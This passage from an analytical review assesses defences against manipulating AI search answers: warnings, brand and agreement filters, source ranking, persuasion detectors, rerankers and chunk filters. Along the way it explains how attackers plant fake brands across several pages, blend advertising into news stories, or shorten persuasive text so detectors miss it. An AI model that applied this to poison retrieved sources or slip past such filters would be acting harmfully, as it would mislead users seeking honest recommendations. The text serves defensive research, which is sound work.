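An AI search engine that has retrieved a blended page can still warn the model about it, move or remove it, or delete suspicious products from the finished answer. Researchers tested all these measures in 2026, but apparently never on a news story with an inserted advertisement. Simple warnings and filters either stopped few fake recommendations or also removed many real ones. Trained detectors did much better, but they were tested on attacks that look quite different from the bridge story.

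### Warnings and brand filters

Luo and Chen used FORGE to test four defences against brand replacement on the three highest-ranked pages. They did not test the defences against passage injection, so the results apply only loosely to semantic confusion.

| Defence | Models | Effect on the fake brand | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt urging scepticism | 12 | Average fooled rate rose by 10.5 points, from 43% to 53% | More fake recommendations |
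| Allow only brands the model names without a search | 6 | Removed in 95% of cases | 68% of real brands lost |
| Allow only brands found on at least four of the ten pages | 12 | Removed in 90% of cases | 63% of real brands lost |
| Put editorial sources first | 6 | Fooled rate fell from 50.4% to 42.1% | Some answers newly named the fake brand |

The prompt was an instruction to give less weight to unfamiliar brands, or leave them out, unless several independent sources supported them. It barely helped the six open-weight models, whose average rate fell by 3 points, and the six commercial models got worse by 24 points on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 40% to 84% and GPT-5.4 from 21% to 51%, while o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 barely changed.

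Luo and Chen suggest that the warning draws a model's attention to a name it would otherwise have ignored, and that this does the most harm when the model was already fairly safe. The second claim doesn't fit all of their data. The rate for o4-mini rose 2 points from 28%, while the rate for Claude Opus 4.7 rose 32 points from 48%.

A simpler explanation may be the fake brand's presence on three of the ten pages. A model checking for brands supported by several sources could easily have accepted it. If so, the same prompt might do less harm, or even help, when only one page mentions the Halvern 3. Nobody seems to have tested this.

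The filter based on the model's own knowledge prompts the model for five brands before the search, then deletes any recommendation that isn't on that list. This is almost certain to remove an invented name. It also removes many real products, probably in part because the list is so short. A model may be able to name twenty good brands and list a different five each time. A longer list would spare more real products, but any version would still block genuine new ones, and finding those is one reason to search the web.

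The agreement filter's results depend heavily on its threshold. When Luo and Chen required a brand to appear on at least three pages, the filter caught 2% of the fakes and still removed 49% of the real brands. Requiring four pages caught 90% of the fakes because they had planted the fake brand on exactly three, so a promoter who reached a fourth page would get through.

A threshold of two pages would be enough to stop a single blended page. It would remove at most 49% of real brands from the same answers, because it could not remove more than the threshold of three did. This may be the most promising of the four defences against semantic confusion, but it counts pages rather than independent sources, so two copies of the altered bridge story on different websites would pass.

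### Putting trusted sources first

For the last of the four defences, Luo and Chen sorted the retrieved pages by who can publish on each website. Editorial sites, which included news media and brands' official sites, came first, followed by commercial sites and then sites where anyone can post. They classified 63 domains by hand and treated every other domain as commercial. The model received the same ten pages, with the same text, in a different order.

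The fooled rate fell for all six models, by 16.9 points for Ministral-3R, 11.6 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 9.8 for GLM-4.6V-Flash. The drops for the other three were not statistically significant. Across 1,350 pairs of answers, the new order removed the fake brand from 219 answers and introduced it into 106 others, a net reduction of 17%.

The 106 new failures probably arose because the altered pages included every type of page. For example, if an altered forum thread ranked first and an altered magazine article ranked third, sorting would move the thread down but might put the article at the top. In FORGE, a single altered page had by far the most influence in that position.

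Source ranking could backfire against semantic confusion attacks because it rates the whole website, while the promotional text is in one paragraph. A promoter who gets a paragraph onto a genuine news site, whether by paying, hacking the site or posting a comment, benefits from any rule that ranks news first. The rule could lift the page from eighth place, where it would have had little effect, to first. Even a copied story on an unknown domain would count as commercial and rank above every forum.

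Chen and colleagues similarly warn that redirects and comments on reputable sites are more dangerous when an engine already favours well-known sites, although they consider this preference good for quality overall. They found that ChatGPT's share of links to highly ranked domains was nearly 50% higher than Google's.

Source ranking still makes the attack harder, because getting text into a newspaper usually costs money, unlike posting on a forum. It seems a reasonable defence against spam in general, but a poor one against promotional text inside real news.

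### Detecting persuasive text

*SCI-Defense*, first posted in May 2026 and since revised, proposes a defence that looks for text written to persuade the model. It assumes the attacker is a seller who controls one of about ten product listings or web passages that a language model will rank. The seller can add text and test it on a ranking model, but doesn't know what the defence looks for. In the main attacks, the added text was either a step-by-step analysis that ended by choosing the product or a set of glowing first-person reviews.

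The defence has GPT-4o-mini rate each candidate from 0 to 1 on five persuasive devices: appeals to authority, popularity, urgency, comparisons that run down rivals, and a narrative that leads the reader to a verdict. If *s*<sub>j</sub> are the ratings, *w*<sub>j</sub> fixed weights that add up to 1, and *m* the highest rating, the score is

$$S=\max\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{5}w_j s_j,\; b(m)\Big),\qquad b(m)=0.5+0.6\,(m-0.65)\ \text{ if } m\ge 0.65,\ \text{otherwise } 0$$

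The system flags a candidate when *S* reaches 0.55 and moves it to the bottom of the ranking. One device rated 0.8 is enough, since it gives a score of 0.59, but ratings of 0.5 on all five devices give only 0.5. The Halvern 3 paragraph claims that the light outlasts all others and that commuters love it, so the judge would have to rate at least one of those claims at 0.8 for the page to be flagged. If it rated both at 0.7 and everything else at zero, the score would be 0.53 and the page would pass.

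Two smaller checks look for unnatural strings and exaggerated relevance, but the persuasion ratings accounted for nearly all the detections. The system detected 89.6% of the analyses and 96.2% of the reviews, and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 5,754 honest texts. It blocked 449 of the 467 attacks that had pushed a product into the top three.

*SCI-Defense* also did little harm to honest sellers. In a smaller test, it pushed 0.6% of honest items out of the top three. Paraphrasing every listing or cutting each one to 500 characters blocked nearly as many attacks or just as many, but pushed out 4.0% and 4.5% of honest items. *SCI-Defense* needs an extra model call for every candidate, which could be slow and expensive for an engine that retrieves dozens of pages per question.

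Like semantic confusion, these attacks add promotion to a genuine description, but the promotion makes up much more of the text. The median attacked text had 4,444 characters and the median honest one 1,240, so promotion probably made up around 70% of a typical attacked listing, compared with 10% of the bridge story.

When the researchers shortened the attacks so that listings were no longer than honest ones, the attacks became weaker but harder to detect. The shortened attacks put the product in the top three in 17.5% to 19% of cases, down from 51%, and the defence reduced this only to 15% to 19%. A looser setting, which wrongly flags about 2.5% of honest texts, cut the success rate of one version of the shortened attacks from 17.5% to 5.4%.

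In tests with another set of added texts, intended to be 120 to 220 words long, detection depended heavily on the wording. The defence caught all 120 texts that invented endorsements and all 120 that invented popularity, but only 26% of those that gently blended several kinds of persuasion. It missed all six successful attacks in that last group. In the main test, it caught 50% of added analyses and 77% of added reviews in web passages, compared with 98% and 100% in Amazon listings.

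None of the tests used a news story containing a restrained advertisement, which would combine both difficulties. Genuine news also quotes experts and compares products, so the 1.2% false-positive rate may not hold for it. topcited.ai, a company listed among the authors' affiliations, already uses the system.

### Demoting pages rewritten for AI search

A promoter can also rewrite a page to suit an AI search engine without adding anything false. Li, Shao and colleagues tested a defence against this in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (September 2026). In their test, an attacker uses one of seven GEO methods to rewrite one of ten candidate pages while keeping its facts. An ordinary reranker then passes five pages to the model.

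Their system, GEO Defender, first changes the reranker. Let π₀(*d*|*q*) be the original reranker's probability of preferring page *d* for question *q*, and π<sub>θ</sub>(*d*|*q*) the adapted one's. The adjustment to each page is

$$r(q,d)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(d\mid q)}{\pi_0(d\mid q)}$$

A page whose probability falls from 30% to 10%, for example, has an adjustment of about −1.1. Training uses pairs of an honest page *d*<sub>w</sub> and a rewritten page *d*<sub>l</sub>, and minimises

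$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(q,d_w)-r(q,d_l)\,]\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function and β sets the strength of the preference. This pushes the rewritten page down relative to both its own original and another honest page. A further term keeps the adjustments to the two honest pages similar, so that the reranker doesn't simply promote one of them.

The second part is written advice that the answering model receives with each question. Another model compiles this advice by comparing answers that relied on a rewritten page, or ignored too many honest pages, with answers that did neither.

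Li and colleagues' defence reduced the share of answers that used the rewritten page from 50.32% to 6.20% across five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. It also raised the use of honest pages from 87.80% to 94.12% of its level when no page had been altered. They built the defence from only 36 examples covering three of the rewriting methods, and it also worked on the other four.

On GPT-5.5, the reranker alone, which changes the pages that reach the model, reduced the use of rewritten pages from 45.45% to 10.06% and kept the use of honest pages at 98.79%. Advising the model without the reranker reduced the use of rewritten pages about as much, to 10.39%, but the use of honest pages fell to 77.99%.

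They also tested a fixed warning about manipulated sources, which reduced the average attack rate only from 50.32% to 46.98%. It reduced attacks more on GPT-5.5, but the use of honest pages also fell, from 89.66% to 71.67%. This warning didn't backfire as Luo and Chen's did, perhaps partly because it was about sources rather than unfamiliar brands. Still, neither experiment gives much reason to rely on a general instruction to be careful.

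GEO Defender's main weakness is that it may penalise honest publishers. Li and colleagues accept that optimisation and manipulation differ in intent, not technique. A museum that rewrote its visitor page with clearer headings and more statistics could fall in the ranking just as a manipulator would. Their measure of honest evidence counts only pages that nobody rewrote, so it can't show how often honest rewrites would be penalised.

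They also did not test promotional text inserted into a news story. A spammer who copies a story leaves most of its wording alone, so a reranker trained to detect rewritten prose would be unlikely to demote the copy. Developers could presumably train the same system on pairs of stories, one clean and one with promotional text inserted.

### Removing chunks that contain false claims

In *Counter-GEO-Bench*, Zheng, Zhao and Yang (2026) tested defences against rewritten pages that do contain a falsehood. For each of 247 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote one of five web pages to state a false claim in at least three places and support it with invented experts, studies or statistics. It also wrote a version that improved the page's presentation without changing its facts. A retrieval system split the pages into 512-token chunks and gave the twelve highest-ranked chunks to one of three open-weight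 models.

Answers that simply asserted the false claim scored 1, and those that hedged it or also gave the truth scored 0.5. The table shows average success and how many harmless chunks each filter blocked.

| Filter | Attack success | Original chunks blocked | Honestly rewritten chunks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7% | none | none |
| Granite Guardian | 54.0% | 0.43% | 0.29% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 52.5% | 0.65% | 0.47% |
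| C-GEO Guard | 29.2% | 2.30% | 2.16% |

Granite Guardian, from IBM, and Llama Guard 3, from Meta, are general safety filters designed to detect harmful content. A fluent page with a wrong fact doesn't contain any, and a polite advertisement wouldn't either.

A fourth defence, NVIDIA's NeMo Self-Check, has the model check whether its answer follows from its sources. With Llama 4 Scout, it rejected 98.4% of answers based on unaltered pages. With the other two models, attacks still succeeded 51.1% of the time. Even a perfect check of this kind would miss semantic confusion, because an answer that recommends the Halvern 3 does follow from a page that praises it.

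Zheng and colleagues built their own detector, C-GEO Guard, which turns each chunk into a vector and compares it with the average vectors of eight types of manipulation. It cut attack success by nearly half and hardly changed answer quality, but they had trained it on rewrites made with the same instructions as the test attacks. When the attacks used independently written instructions that didn't require the claim to appear three times, it cut success by about a third, from 50.6% to 34.4%.

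They also report that Granite Guardian strengthened attacks on Llama 4 Scout, making 74 answers worse and 57 better. They argue that it had removed honest chunks that contradicted the false claim. This is unlikely to be the main cause because, by their own figures, the filter blocked 0.61% of about 2,780 chunks, or roughly 17, so it could have changed the sources for at most about 17 questions. Most of the 131 changes must have come from ordinary variation between runs.

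The benchmark is somewhat closer to semantic confusion than GEO Defender's tests are, because it tests for promotion-like claims in separate chunks of otherwise useful pages. But its false claims concern the question itself and run through the whole page, whereas the Halvern 3 appears in three sentences about something else. A filter that caught those sentences would also discard the news in the same chunk.

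### Proposals without a test

Chen and colleagues suggest defences for each phase of AI search but did not test them. When the engine interprets a question, it could check how stable its rewritten queries are, which might reveal text aimed at predictable rewrites. During retrieval, it could check redirects and how consistently a source appears across different queries. For the writing phase, they call for protection against text that biases the model.

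The retrieval signals would work better on some blended pages than on others. Gambling pages often link or redirect visitors to the promoted site, so checking for redirects could catch some of them, but the Halvern 3 story might contain no link.

Tang and colleagues recommend looking at accounts as well as articles. An engine could treat pages from a coordinated group as one source and consider an account's history when ranking its posts. Platforms could screen accounts for the signs of coordination that identified the network. Tang and colleagues did not test whether any of these measures improves AI answers.

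Their data suggest that matching titles alone would help only a little. About 14% of the placements they compared had a nearly identical title on another account, and 7.5% had an identical one. The rule they used to identify accounts would also need work before a platform could safely enforce it, since it wrongly accepted most of the few ordinary accounts in their check. Account history does not help with a new website that has published one copied story. Grouping copies could still fix the weakness in the agreement filter, because two versions of the bridge story would then count as one source.

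Chen and colleagues also suggest that an engine could use visible labels to show where a link comes from or how credible the source is, so that users rely less on the answer alone. A "local news" label beside the Halvern 3 would make the advertisement more convincing, while "found on one page, no independent review" would warn the user. No one seems to have tested either kind of label on blended pages. Search Engine Roundtable reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had instead made ChatGPT's sources less visible.

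### What search providers say they do

Google enforces its spam policies with automated systems and human reviewers, and may lower a site's ranking or remove it from results. The policies cover parts of semantic confusion, such as republishing another site's content with slight changes, combining text from different pages without adding value, and adding content to a hacked site. When Google extended the wording to AI answers in May 2026, it said it might act against sites that use spam to appear in them, according to Search Engine Land's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*.

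Promotion on a genuine news site is harder to address. Google's site reputation policy covers outside content that a site publishes mainly to exploit its own good ranking. It exempts press-release services and any advertorials meant for the publication's readers. Whether the policy applies therefore depends on the content's purpose, which is hard to establish from the page. Google also generally presumes that a new page matches the quality of the rest of its domain, which helps a promoter who gets content onto a good site.

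Penalties also vary by region: reviewers can act directly against the offending pages outside the European Economic Area, while Google may instead rank them separately from the main site within it. Both measures apply to pages or sections, so they are poorly suited to one paid paragraph in an otherwise genuine article.

Google says its AI search features rely on its main ranking systems, and that Gemini uses filtering and quality checks to prevent large-scale manipulation. OpenAI says it takes steps to detect and expose low-credibility sources and suspected covert influence. PPC Land's *How brands manipulate ChatGPT to dominate AI search results* reports both statements, neither of which includes a success rate. Search Engine Roundtable reported that Google finished releasing a spam update in June 2026, but this doesn't establish that the update had any effect on blended pages.

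ChatGPT's heavy use of a search operator that limits results to one website may be more relevant. Willison (2026), in *ChatGPT search now uses the site:operator at scale*, pointed to tracking data from Promptwatch, a company that sells GEO tools, showing that this began around the release of GPT-5.6 in August. A writer for Search Engine Journal thinks OpenAI does this partly to keep spam out of answers, but OpenAI has not confirmed it.

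If that is right, ChatGPT would have much more trouble finding a copied bridge story on an unknown domain, but not a paid paragraph on a newspaper's own site. The paid paragraph might also have less competition.
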